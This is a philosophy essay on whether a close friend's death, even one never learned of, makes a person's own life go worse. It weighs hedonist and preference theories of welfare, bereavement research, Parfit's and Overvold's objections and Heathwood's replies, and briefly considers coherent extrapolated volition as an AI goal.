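# Is a Friend's Loss One's Own Loss? Caring, Personal Welfare and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

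## The question and the ideas it needs

People commonly speak of a death as a loss to the dead man's friends as well as to him. The theory of welfare, or well-being, is the part of moral philosophy concerned with what makes a life go well for the person living it. One question in this field is whether the friends literally lose something, so that their own lives go worse. People care about many things that happen to others, sometimes far away and without ever learning the outcome, and it is not obvious that all of this caring affects their own welfare.

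Suppose Ann cares about Ben, and compare two universes that both contain Ann. Ben is alive in one and missing from the other, either because he has died or because he never existed. Is Ann herself worse off without him, or has only something she values gone badly?

### What Ann may want

"Cares about" covers several different wishes. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle lists several ways people define a friend, and three of them fit Ann. They define a friend as someone who wishes for and does what is good for the other person, as someone who wishes the other "to exist and live, for his sake", or as someone who lives with the other. So Ann may want Ben to fare well, she may want him to exist, and she may want to be with him.

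One of these wishes can be fulfilled when another is not. If Ben moves to another continent and thrives there, Ann loses his company but nothing else she wanted. If he stays next door with a painful disease, she keeps his company, but he does not fare well. Aristotle's examples of people who wish another to exist are mothers and friends who have quarrelled, and friends who have quarrelled can want each other to be alive without wanting to see each other. The wish that Ben exist can even conflict with the wish that he fare well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, life may be worse than no life at all for a person in terrible and permanent agony. If Ben were in that state, Ann might want, for his sake, that he not live on.

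We can call Ann's preference that Ben exist the existence preference. It needs its own name because a universe without Ben cannot satisfy it, whatever else is true there. Like her wish that he fare well, it is an other-regarding preference, meaning one about how things go for somebody else. But her wish to be with him is at least partly about her own life.

### Worse, worse by her values, and worse for her

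Three claims about the universe without Ben are easy to confuse. The first is that it is worse, full stop. The second is that it is worse by Ann's values, meaning that she would rank it below the universe with him in it. The third is that it is worse for Ann, meaning that her own life goes less well there.

Suppose Ann loves Ben, a cruel dictator. The universe may well be better without him, yet worse by her values. Or suppose Ann ruins her own health nursing Ben through a long illness. By her values this is better than leaving him to strangers, but it seems worse for her. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, cites the philosopher Robert Adams for the point that what an altruistic person would prefer on the whole, with full knowledge, is not necessarily what is best for her.

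The idea of something being good for a person needs the most care. The serenity of a Vermeer painting, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but it may or may not be good for the giver. Likewise, Ben's existence may be good, and good for Ben, but this does not tell us whether it is good for Ann. Stephen Darwall has suggested that what contributes to a person's welfare is whatever one ought to want for her sake, in so far as one cares for her. On this view, the question is whether somebody who cared about Ann, and had no interest in Ben, should be sorry for her sake that he is missing.

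In 1903, G. E. Moore argued that "good for me" made no sense as a separate notion. When someone calls pleasure good for him, Moore thought, he can mean only that the pleasure is good or that his getting it is good. If that is right, "worse for Ann" adds nothing to "worse", and the puzzle about her disappears. The encyclopedia's reply is that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, that a single notion of goodness is enough for every evaluative judgement. Thomas Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021, and Eden Lin answered it in 2025.

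Friendship also seems to threaten the distinction. In the Aristotelian tradition a friend is "another self", so what benefits Ben benefits Ann. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against concluding that Ben's welfare is simply a part of Ann's. Her welfare can depend on his without consisting in it. And if Ann and Ben were literally one person, there would be no second person whose loss one could ask about. The hard part is to say what kind of dependence this is and how far it extends.

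### Theories of welfare

Whether a friend's loss is one's own depends in large part on what welfare consists in. Theories of welfare are usually divided into hedonism, preference-satisfaction views (also known as desire theories) and objective list views, a division that the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) traces to Derek Parfit's 1984 work.

Hedonists hold that a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. Jeremy Bentham measured the value of an experience by its duration and intensity; J. S. Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of basic animal pleasure. If hedonists are right, Ben affects Ann's welfare only through what she feels. Some philosophers who reject hedonism keep a weaker claim, the experience requirement, on which nothing can affect a person's welfare unless it affects her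 experience. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard objection to both views. The machine would give Ann whatever experiences she thought most valuable, which could include a lifetime of what seemed to be Ben's company, and she would never know that he was not there. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, since people want to do certain things, not just have the impression of doing them. Hedonists reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so believing that friends and achievements matter in themselves brings more pleasure, and the intuition against the machine may just be a product of that useful belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as a stand-off and criticises the habit of dismissing hedonism after only a brief discussion of the thought experiment.

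On the preference-satisfaction view, a person's welfare consists in getting what she wants. In the simplest form that Heathwood describes, it is good in itself for her when something she wants happens and bad for her when it doesn't. Most adherents add that the stronger the preference, the greater the benefit or harm. A preference is fulfilled if what she wants happens, even if she doesn't feel fulfilled or never finds out. The experience machine is therefore no objection to the view, because Ann wanted Ben's company and doesn't have it on the machine. The view owes much of its standing to economics. A. C. Pigou, an early welfare economist, took welfare to be a matter of states of consciousness and measured them by people's desires, which he measured in money. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. Adherents disagree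 about which preferences matter. On the unrestricted view, every preference counts, whatever it is about, so Ann's wishes for Ben count too. Restricted views count only some preferences, usually those about the person's own life.

Objective list theorists think that welfare includes goods, typically knowledge and friendship, that are neither pleasant experiences nor satisfied preferences. They differ on what puts an item on the list; perfectionists, for instance, say that such goods perfect human nature. Critics find the approach élitist because it seems to imply that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. Some theorists have responded with hybrid views, on which an item benefits a person only if she also enjoys it or wants it. Heathwood argues that a preference theorist can explain why friendship looks like an objective good, since nearly everyone wants friends.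 He then considers a strange person with no interest in friends, and finds it at least as plausible that friendship would do her no good as that it would benefit her. Ann does want Ben's friendship, so the theories may agree that she has something valuable but disagree about what makes it valuable, and hence about exactly what she stands to lose.

### Harm

To claim that Ben's death harms Ann, one needs an account of harm as well as a theory of welfare. The most prominent account is comparative. As Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, formulates it, a person suffers a harm if and only if an event occurs such that she would have been better off in its absence. Write W for how well Ann's life goes, taken as a whole. Then Ben's death harms her if and only if

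W(Ben lives on) > W(Ben dies),

and the natural measure of the harm is the difference between the two. If this harm consists in, or comes through, the harm to Ben, it is a vicarious harm.

The formula combines all gains and losses into one net result. Unruh distinguishes overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect. In Unruh's example, a football player who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal may be better off overall because of the bonus she earns, but the twisted ankle is still a harm. If Ben leaves Ann a fortune, his death could likewise harm her in one respect and leave her better off overall.

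Johansson and Risberg collect several well-known counterexamples to the comparative account in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*. In one, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, but would otherwise have sprayed it in both. Batman is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so the account implausibly implies that the Joker has not harmed him. In another, an essentially omniscient being believes that Robin is in pain, and would have lacked this belief only if Robin had not been in pain. Robin would therefore have been better off if the being had not formed the belief, so the account implies that forming it harms Robin, even though it does nothing to him. Johansson and Risberg conclude that to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely, and that no simple counterfactual captures this.

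This probably doesn't matter much for Ann when Ben dies, provided we stipulate that he would otherwise have lived on much as before and that they would have stayed friends. It matters more for a universe that never contained Ben, because no event there takes him away and it is less clear what to compare with what. On the main rival, the causal account, an event harms a person by causing her to be in a bad state, so that account also requires an event.

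### Coherent extrapolated volition

People often want things out of ignorance. Heathwood imagines someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many preference theorists respond by counting what a person would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. This creates another problem, which James Griffin illustrated with caviar. A better-educated Griffin might love it, but serving it to the actual Griffin would not benefit him. A standard answer, which Peter Railton developed, is to ask what the informed self would want the actual self to get.

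Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, used a closely related idea to define a goal for a superintelligent AI. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but there is a good sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his volition. For harder questions, finding Fred's volition means asking what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished he were. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives three directions in which to extrapolate: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge and self-control. The result is a person's extrapolated volition, which can be far from anything she would say today. In the 2004 version, the AI should be much slower to act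 on a distant, barely comprehensible wish than to heed a distant warning.

The AI should then act where the extrapolated volitions of existing people agree, which is what "coherent" refers to. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference of 60%. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but people are unlikely to agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should leave them alone on that matter. The procedure starts from what people would want rather than from a measure of how well their lives go, even though Yudkowsky says that the aim is to help people, and one of his reasons for giving Fred box B is that Fred would be happier with it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral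 theory)* presents extrapolated volition as a theory of what is right, or of which outcomes people should want, and names Railton's theory among its closest antecedents. But Railton asked what a person's informed self would want because he was trying to find out what is good for that person, whereas Yudkowsky asks a similar question to find out what an AI should do.

### Why the answer matters

If a careless driver kills Ben, Ann can complain on his behalf. Whether she can also complain of being harmed herself depends on whether her life goes worse without him. The question also matters to any moral theory that adds up welfare. To judge how bad Ben's death is, a utilitarian must decide whether to count only Ben's loss or Ann's as well, and if Ben had many friends, there could be many more losses to count.

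For coherent extrapolated volition, the issue is whether giving people what they want also serves their welfare. A commenter on Arbital's page observed that many people have preferences about the world as well as about their own lives. Ann's existence preference is one of these. V is how highly Ann would rank a universe if she were fully informed, and W, as before, is how well her own life goes in it. Extrapolation is an attempt to find V. If V and W always rise and fall together, an AI that gives Ann more of what she would want also makes her better off. If V can rise when W does not, the AI might keep Ben alive, as she would want, without benefiting her, or even make her life worse for his sake, with her full approval.

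## Grief, lost company and the loss one never learns of

On any of the main theories of welfare, Ben's death can harm Ann through her experience. She grieves, and she goes without his conversation, company and help. Hedonists count the pain and the lost pleasure directly. Preference theorists count them because she wanted to avoid the pain and have the pleasure, and objective list theorists usually include pleasure among the goods. The typical size of this harm is an empirical question.

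### What happens to people whose friends die

Most research on bereavement concerns spouses and other relatives. Liu, Forbat and Anderson (2019), in *Death of a close friend*, studied the loss of friends using the Household, Income and Labour Dynamics in Australia survey (HILDA), an annual survey of the same people. Between 2002 and 2015, 26,515 people answered a question about whether a close friend had died in the past twelve months, and 9,586 reported such a death at least once. Respondents also rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and completed a standard health questionnaire with several scores from 0 to 100, including mental health and general health.

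The bereaved were on average ten years older than people who had not lost a friend, more religious and more likely to live in poor areas, so a direct comparison would be misleading. Liu and colleagues therefore reweighted the comparison group to resemble the bereaved in age, sex, marital status, personality and other background characteristics. They classed people as less socially active if they met friends or relatives from outside the household at most once a month, as about 22% of the bereaved did. The table gives the estimated gap between the bereaved and the comparison group. For less active people, the gap is the sum of two coefficients that Liu and colleagues report separately.

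| Time since the friend's death | Mental health (0–100), more active | Mental health, less active | Life satisfaction (0–10), more active | Life satisfaction, less active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 months | −0.17 | −4.85 | +0.04 | −0.28 |
| 7–9 months | −0.32 | −6.25 | 0.00 | −0.42 |
| 10–12 months | −1.36 | −5.79 | −0.07 | −0.33 |
| 2 years | −0.09 | −5.27 | +0.02 | −0.22 |
| 4 years | +0.27 | −5.07 | +0.08 | −0.21 |

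For the more active majority, a close friend's death made almost no difference to mental health or life satisfaction, apart from a dip around the first anniversary. Their general health was 1 to 2.6 points worse throughout. The less active did much worse, and Liu and colleagues infer that other friends and relatives lessen the harm.

That may be right, but they do not list low social activity among their controls, and isolated people may have poorer mental health whether or not a friend has died. The gap barely shrinks in four years, which would be odd if grief were the main cause. Their finding that women suffer more than men is open to a similar doubt, because the bereaved men in that analysis had better mental health after four years than the comparison group. The survey also did not record how the friend died. The typical effect seems modest, and the size of the effect on isolated people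 remains uncertain.

Even people who lose a spouse often recover sooner than one might expect. The psychologist George Bonanno and his colleagues followed married people from before one partner died. *The Psychobiology of Bereavement and Health*, a review article, reports that about 66% of the surviving spouses were resilient, 14.5% had chronic depression, 10% had been depressed but improved, and 9% had chronic grief. Most of the resilient spouses still went through a period of distress and yearning.

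The minority who do not recover can do very badly. Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Grief trajectories and long-term health effects in bereaved relatives*, studied 1,735 Danish relatives of terminally ill patients, most of them partners. From shortly before the death until three years after it, grief symptoms stayed low in 670 relatives and high in 107. Over the next seven years, the high group died at nearly twice the rate of the low group, after adjustment for age, illness and other differences (hazard ratio 1.88, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.21). Their odds of taking antidepressants were more than five times as high. But they had also taken more antidepressants and seen their doctors more often before the death, so bereavement may not explain the whole difference.

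Grief and lost company are separate harms, though most of these figures combine them. *Emotional vs. social loneliness and prolonged grief* (Vedder, O'Connor and Boelen, 2025) distinguishes emotional loneliness, roughly the lack of a close attachment, from social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle. Prolonged grief was associated with emotional loneliness but not with social loneliness, and it predicted later emotional loneliness rather than the other way round. This fits the idea that grievers miss the person they lost more than they miss company in general.

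Some of the harm may have little to do with grief or lost company. Dan Moller's *Love and Death* (2007) cites research on elderly couples in which a man's risk of dying rose after his wife died and, especially after the first few months, rose about as much if she had instead been hospitalized with a hip injury. Since the hospitalized wives were still alive, Moller suspects that the cause is less often extreme grief than the ordinary trouble that follows when two people depend on each other.

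### What quick recovery shows

Moller asks what we should think of how quickly people recover from the death of someone they love. He writes mainly about spouses, though he thinks much of his argument applies to other kinds of love. Suppose Ann is miserable for two months after Ben's death and is then as cheerful and busy as she was before. According to what Moller calls the Adaptive Theory, the best reaction to a loss is the one that most promotes the survivor's own interests. Ann has done well by that standard, and Moller grants that the theory may be true, but he still thinks there is something to regret.

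Moller rejects the suspicion that Ann never cared much about Ben. People make sacrifices for those they love and suffer over even their minor misfortunes, which is good evidence that they care. People also adapt to spinal injuries and to being refused tenure, and nobody concludes that they never cared about their health or careers. *Grief and Recovery* (Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder 2017) adds a study in which researchers interviewed about 1,500 married people and followed them for nearly ten years. Those who coped well after a spouse died had had marriages of much the same quality as everyone else's.

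According to Moller, quick recovery does show that the dead person was less important to the survivor than both had assumed. A player is important to a baseball team if the team does badly without him and cannot easily find another like him. If Ann does just as well after Ben's death, she did not need him very much. If a new friend soon fills his place, he was also replaceable, even if she badly needed a companion.

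In his other argument, Moller suggests that emotions are part of how we perceive value, so someone who believes a friend has died but feels almost nothing has not fully taken in the death. On this argument, adaptation protects Ann by making her partly blind to what she has lost. After the first month or two, her reaction no longer matches the value of the friendship, and to that extent she is deluded about her own situation.

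These two arguments conflict about Ann's own loss. If Ben was unimportant to her because she does well without him, she has lost little and has little to be blind to. Doing well without him is poor evidence of how much he mattered, however, if she is blind to a great loss. Moller could reply that "importance" in the first argument means only being needed, and that a friendship can be precious without being needed. But then Ann's recovery is evidence only of how much she needed Ben, not of how much worse her life is without him.

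Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder raise a related objection. A baseball team exists to win games, so a player can matter to it only by helping it win. People also care about what kind of person they are and which life they lead, and Ben may have mattered to Ann by shaping these. Perhaps he gave her a love of modern dance, or made her question convictions she had never examined. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder also argue that Ben may be replaceable as a source of security or amusement, but Ann's affection was for his particular humour, not for humour wherever she might find it. If she later becomes attached to somebody else's particular qualities, it does not follow that Ben's never mattered. They also dispute the claim about blindness, since a short period of intense grief may leave a person with a lasting understanding of what she has lost.

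This seems a good defence of the friendship, but it does less to show that Ann is still worse off years later. If Ben's influence survives in her love of dance, she has kept something of his. And her love of his particular humour does not show that her life goes any worse with a different friend whose humour she loves as much.

Smuts, in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, argues that the prospect of recovering dismays us because we will no longer care for the person we loved, and that Moller's worry about losing insight does not capture this. In Psyche's *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, an essayist whose grief for a mother passed quickly finds the change puzzling. The mother was still dead and still mattered, so the reason for grieving seemed as good as ever, yet it would have been a mistake to keep grieving as intensely.

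Whether Ann's fast recovery shows that her loss was small therefore depends on one's theory of welfare. For a hedonist it is direct evidence, because if Ann is as happy after two months as she would have been with Ben alive, her loss consists of two bad months. For someone who thinks that friendship benefits Ann beyond the pleasure it brings, her recovery is much weaker evidence, because she still does not have Ben. More data on how bereaved people feel will not show which theory is right. A more useful test is to consider cases in which Ann's experience stays the same whether Ben lives or dies.

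### A death Ann never hears of

Suppose Ben emigrates to a remote island. He and Ann have said a final goodbye, and neither expects to write. A year later he drowns. Ann never hears of it, and for the rest of her life she thinks fondly of him living on the island. She would have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings if he had lived to be ninety.

The experience requirement implies that his death did not affect her welfare. Write E(x) for the whole course of Ann's experience if events go in way x, with W as before. Then the requirement is that

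if E(x) = E(y), then W(x) = W(y).

Hedonists must accept this, since two lives that feel the same from the inside contain the same pleasure and pain. But someone could also accept it and think that novelty or a sense of beauty counts in addition to pleasure.

For a hedonist, we can write out what Ben's death costs Ann as

loss = P + G − S,

where P is the net pleasure that Ben would have given her from then on, G is the pain of her grief, and S is the extra pleasure she gets from whatever takes his place. When Ben drowns off his island all three are zero, and so is the loss. If he had been secretly planning to come home, P would be positive, and Ann would have lost some happy years without knowing it. So a hedonist can allow that an unnoticed death harms her, but only by the amount of pleasure that she misses.

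The formula also shows how one could cancel Ann's loss without bringing Ben back. A drug that erased all memory of him would reduce G to zero, though she would lose her fond recollections too. That would be enough if he had no more pleasure to give her. Otherwise she would also need a substitute who was equally good company, so that S made up for P. If Ben's identical twin took his place undetected, with the same jokes and the same memories of their schooldays, Ann would not grieve or miss any pleasure, so a hedonist has to say that she has lost nothing.

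Moller imagines a species, the Super-resilient, who would risk their lives for their spouses, but when a spouse dies, the survivor shrugs and checks what is on television. He expects most people to find them troubling, and he contrasts them with the Sub-resilient, who feel a death as deeply after half a century as after half an hour. A hedonist can agree that the Super-resilient are unsettling, and might well not want to marry one, but he cannot accept that they suffer a great loss of welfare without feeling it.

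### Deceived lives and the experience machine

The experience requirement has some support apart from hedonism. When Ben drowns, nothing changes in Ann's mind or body, and it is hard to see how her life could go worse if she herself has not changed. Tomasik (2006) reports in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* that Peter Singer, for many years a leading preference utilitarian, came to hold that only consciously experienced events matter. The obvious reply is that some facts about Ann involve more than her mind and body. Her friendship with Ben and his trust in her are facts about her as well as about him, and they may be the kind of facts that make a life go well.

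A more ambitious argument for the requirement starts from the observation that only sentient beings seem to have welfare. Nothing is good or bad for a stone in the way that things are good or bad for Ann. If welfare depends entirely on experience, this is what we should expect, and defenders of the requirement challenge everyone else to explain it. But the things that make a life go well, such as friendship, knowledge or getting what one wants, may be available only to creatures with minds. That would explain why a stone has no welfare without implying that every change in Ann's welfare must involve a change in her experience.

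The case against the requirement rests mostly on examples. In one of Tomasik's, a friend goes to take a shower and leaves you alone with a diary marked private. If you read it and she never finds out, her experience is unaffected, yet many people would say that you have done something bad to her. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because reading the diary may wrong your friend without making her life go worse.

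Lifelong deception is harder to explain away. Suppose Ben dies, and his brother, who can imitate his style, writes to Ann in his name for thirty years. She treasures the letters and shares her secrets in reply. Now suppose instead that Ben lived and wrote all the letters himself. Ann feels the same in both lives, but it is natural to think the second is better for her and to feel sorry for her in the first. If the second is better for her, the experience requirement is false. The brother has wronged her, but that does not seem to fully explain the pity, since many would still pity her if a computer fault had generated the letters and no one had deceived her on purpose.

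Nozick's experience machine is the extreme case of this. Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, argues that we should compare two lives that feel exactly alike, one on the machine and one off it, and ask which is better for the person who lives it, rather than ask whether we would plug in. Ann might refuse to plug in because Ben needs her, which would show that she cares about him but not that her own life would go worse on the machine. Asking about the lives themselves removes this reason for refusing. Lin thinks the comparison gives us some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one.

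A defender of the requirement can still question what the intuition is about. We know that the letters are false and Ann does not, and it is difficult to picture her life without picturing the day she finds out. Even if we stipulate that she never will, we may still react as if she will. We may also be judging that her life is less admirable or less meaningful, and mistaking this for a judgement about her welfare.

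The opponent can ask why the discovery would hurt her so much. Thomas Nagel argued that it is more natural to say that discovering a betrayal upsets us because betrayal is bad for us than to say that betrayal is bad for us because discovering it would upset us. The same seems true of the letters. Ann would be appalled to learn of them because she would realise that something had been wrong for thirty years.

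It is less clear how far this helps with Ben's death. If Ann learned many years later that he had drowned, she would be upset, but she might well be upset for him. Her grief would show that she thought something bad had happened, but that could be the loss of his life rather than any change in hers. The drowning also differs from the forged letters and the machine, where Ann's own activities are not what she takes them to be, since she is confiding in nobody. When Ben drowns off his island, she is mistaken only in thinking that he is still alive. She has done everything she believes she has done, and their friendship was as she remembers it.

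So one can accept the experience machine argument and give up the experience requirement without thinking that the drowning harms Ann. Whether it harms her depends on which unnoticed facts affect her welfare. The simplest proposal is that a fact does so whenever she has a preference about it.

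## If every preference counts, the friend's loss is one's own

This proposal is the unrestricted view, and it yields a short argument that Ben's death harms Ann:

1. A person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers, and every preference counts.
2. Ann prefers that Ben exist and that he fare well.
3. If Ben dies, Ann does not get what she prefers.
4. So, other things being equal, Ben's death makes Ann worse off.

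Give each of Ann's preferences a weight, which is the difference it makes to her welfare whether she gets what she wants. If her preferences about Ben have a total weight of b, and his death affects nothing else she cares about, then

W(Ben lives on) − W(Ben dies) = b.

In practice, Ann also wants his company and does not want to grieve, so her total loss from his death will usually be more than b. The argument shows only that his death is bad for her in one respect, which is why step 4 needs the words "other things being equal".

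None of the steps involves grief or knowledge. When Ben drowns off his island, Ann loses b because she wants him to be alive and he is not. An undetected identical twin would not make up for the loss, because she wants Ben himself to exist.

### The stranger on the train

Step 1 is the controversial one. Parfit (1984) rejects it in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, on the basis of a single case. He imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. On the unrestricted view, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. The case is usually called the stranger on the train, after an earlier chapter in which Parfit meets a stranger on a train and wants the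 stranger to succeed.

James Griffin made the similar but more general complaint that people's desires range so widely that many of the things they want could not plausibly affect their own well-being. Heathwood calls this the problem of remote desires in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone's Life Go Best”* and reports that it still has no generally accepted solution.

A defender of the unrestricted view might answer that the wish about the stranger does not last. In the train version, Parfit expects to lose the desire later, though not because he will decide that the stranger's success matters less. If a preference counts only when the person still has it at the time of the event, the stranger's success does not benefit someone who has long since stopped thinking about him. There is some reason to ignore past desires. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a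 poet, and he wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, and he thinks most of us would find it hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to write poems. Similarly, if Ann had stopped caring about Ben years ago, his death might be no loss to her.

This answer doesn't cover cases where the wish lasts. A man might think of the stranger every week for thirty years, always hoping that he recovered. It would still seem odd to congratulate this man, for his own sake, on a recovery he never hears about.

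Other cases favour the unrestricted view. A football fan's dearest wish tonight may be that her team win. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, asks how any theory of welfare could deny that, if the team wins, the evening went well for her in at least this respect, although her wish was about the team rather than herself. But the example is appealing partly because the fan normally knows the result and enjoys it. If she is on an expedition with no radio and dies before she hears the score, it is much less obvious that the victory benefited her.

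Ann's case may seem more persuasive than the stranger's because she and Ben are friends, but the unrestricted view can explain the difference only by saying that her preferences about Ben are stronger and last longer. If someone had equally strong and lasting preferences about a stranger, the view implies that the stranger's death would be just as bad for that person as Ben's is for Ann. Anyone who thinks Ann would still lose more must think that the friendship itself matters to her welfare, and not only the strength of her preferences.

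### Can Ann make a sacrifice for Ben?

Overvold (1980) raises a different objection in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*. Some philosophers, including Richard Brandt at one time, had identified a person's self-interest with whatever she most wants to do, all things considered, if she has full information. On this view, her desire for another person's happiness counts just as her desire for a good meal does. But an act of self-sacrifice, as Overvold understands it, must be voluntary, informed and contrary to the agent's self-interest. If every voluntary and informed act is in the agent's self-interest, self-sacrifice is impossible.

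Suppose that Ann can nurse Ben through a long illness. She would give up comfort worth 5 units to her and satisfy a preference about Ben worth 8. On this view of self-interest, nursing him makes her 3 units better off. More generally, let c be the weight of the comfort she gives up and b, as before, the weight of her preferences about Ben. If she chooses freely and knows what she is doing, she nurses him only if b > c, so on this view she is better off by b − c however much she gives up for him.

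Overvold uses "want" broadly enough to cover any motive, so someone who does her duty wants, in this sense, to do it. He thinks Brandt's account uses the word in the same way. Under the theory, then, Ann doesn't make a real sacrifice even if she acts from duty, against her other wishes. Overvold also suggests that "self-sacrifice" properly refers to great losses, but his argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss, because the theory implies there is no loss at all.

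His main example is a father who wants more than anything else to send his four sons to an expensive college. The father is not rich, but he has a huge life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons finish college and lead happy lives. If a person's self-interest is whatever he most wants when fully informed, and the father is fully informed, then he does what is best for himself.

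Many philosophers found the objection convincing. Brandt himself accepted it and concluded that satisfying some of his desires is not in his interest. Amartya Sen had already criticized the desire theory for "definitional egoism" in 1977. D. W. Haslett described a man who burns himself to death to protest against nuclear weapons, thinking that this may greatly benefit humanity. The theory implies that the protest is in the man's own interest because it satisfies his strongest preference.

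A preference theorist can distinguish generous people from selfish ones, but this does not answer the objection that Ann seems to have lost something by nursing Ben, whatever her motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others with one who pushes somebody else onto it. Both do what they most desire, yet we ordinarily think only the second is selfish. The theorist can agree, since the soldiers want very different things, and she can call Ann unselfish because Ann nurses Ben for his sake.

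Overvold thought that returning to hedonism would allow for sacrifice, since Ann might knowingly choose the less pleasant life. But he found hedonism implausible because knowledge and achievement also seem to improve a person's welfare. He instead counted only desires for states of affairs that require the agent to exist, which excludes Ann's wish that Ben recover.

### Heathwood's reply

Heathwood thinks no restriction is necessary. He agrees that an act is not a sacrifice if it is in the agent's best interest. If someone gives to charity and guilt would have left her worse off had she not given, her gift may be admirable, but it is not literally a sacrifice. So he needs to show that Ann can be worse off overall for having nursed Ben, even though she knew what she would lose by it and wanted to do it.

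He distinguishes two easily confused theories. On Life Preferentism, one life is better for Ann than another if and only if she prefers it or, in the idealised version, would prefer it if she were fully and vividly informed. On Desire Satisfactionism, one life is better for her than another if and only if it contains a greater balance of desire satisfaction over frustration. To find this balance, a Desire Satisfactionist doesn't ask Ann which life she prefers, but adds up the occasions in each life when she would get something she wanted at the time and subtracts those when she wouldn't, weighting each by how strongly she wanted it. Both theories are unrestricted, so her desires about Ben count in each.

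The objection refutes Life Preferentism but not Desire Satisfactionism. Heathwood supposes that if the father had not killed himself, he would have occasionally felt guilty about failing to send his sons to college, got over it, and led a long and satisfying life. That life could contain far more satisfied desires than the short one, even though he prefers the short one when he chooses. He therefore gives up something that would have been better for him.

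The same is true of Ann. When she decides to nurse Ben, her preference for helping him beats her preference for comfort by 8 to 5. But these figures record only how strongly she feels at that moment. Suppose the nursing ruins her health, and the satisfactions and frustrations over the rest of her life add up like this:

| Desires over her whole life | Ann nurses Ben | Ann leaves him to strangers |
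|---|---|---|
| About Ben | +24 | −10 |
| For her own health, rest and comfort | −15 | +40 |
| Balance | +9 | +30 |

The frustration about Ben in the last column is small because, in that life, she would gradually stop minding. Her fully informed ranking, V, favours nursing him, even though her own welfare, W, would be 21 units higher if she left him.

Heathwood argues that even a fully informed Ann could choose the life that would satisfy far fewer of her desires. People can know very well what they will want later without being moved by it now, as when they put off going to the dentist. Such a choice doesn't have to be weak-willed either. He imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, she lives in decadence and wants to, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she no longer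 cares that they do. She can see that the decadent life would satisfy more of her desires, but she chooses the toil because she is benevolent now.

There are independent reasons to prefer Desire Satisfactionism, even if this could look like a convenient redefinition. Ann may rank her possible lives one way at thirty and another way at sixty. If her ranking determines which life is better for her, a single life could be good overall at one time and bad overall at another. Heathwood thinks this makes no more sense than asking how long a life was relative to a particular time.

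Parfit gives a related reason for considering what someone would want in each alternative. Suppose he stays home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party. He never regrets it, but he would not have regretted the party either. If never regretting a choice showed that it was the better one, each evening would be better than the other. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading gives him the better evening.

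A critic could still object that Desire Satisfactionism makes Ann's good depend on things she does not care about yet. Connie Rosati describes a widely held requirement that nothing can be good for a person unless she is capable of caring about it. Heathwood answers that the requirement is just as plausible if it includes what she will care about when the time comes. Some people cannot bring themselves to care now about their future welfare, but we don't conclude that they have no future welfare.

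### Sacrifices that pay off at once

The father and Ann both give up satisfactions that would have come years later, but Heathwood also considers a sacrifice that lasts one evening. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night, but she decides to help at a soup kitchen instead. She knows vividly what each evening would be like, and the rest of her life will be the same either way. Since she stays all evening, she presumably wants to be there more than she wants to be dancing. It seems to follow that she satisfies her desires better by staying, and so sacrifices nothing.

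Heathwood points out that this doesn't follow. How good the dance would have been for Alice depends on the desires she would have had there. She would probably have wanted to dance with her partner, hear the next song and finish her drink, and her desire to be at the soup kitchen might have faded. If so, dancing could have been better for her, in which case she did make a sacrifice. To avoid this, the critic must stipulate that at the dance she would have formed few such desires and kept wishing she were at the soup kitchen. But then it is no longer obvious that dancing would have been better for her.

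This seems right about Alice, but a similar answer is much less convincing when helping a friend means giving up much more. Suppose Ben has committed a crime, and Ann can confess to it and spend thirty years in prison in his place. If she doesn't, a drug will make her forget all of this, and she will spend those years contentedly in her garden, believing that Ben is free, while he is in prison. In either life, she wants Ben to be free more than she wants everything that prison would take from her. That desire is satisfied every day if she confesses and frustrated every day, without her knowing, if she doesn't. If the desire is strong enough, Desire Satisfactionism implies that Ann is better off in prison, and so that confessing is no sacrifice.

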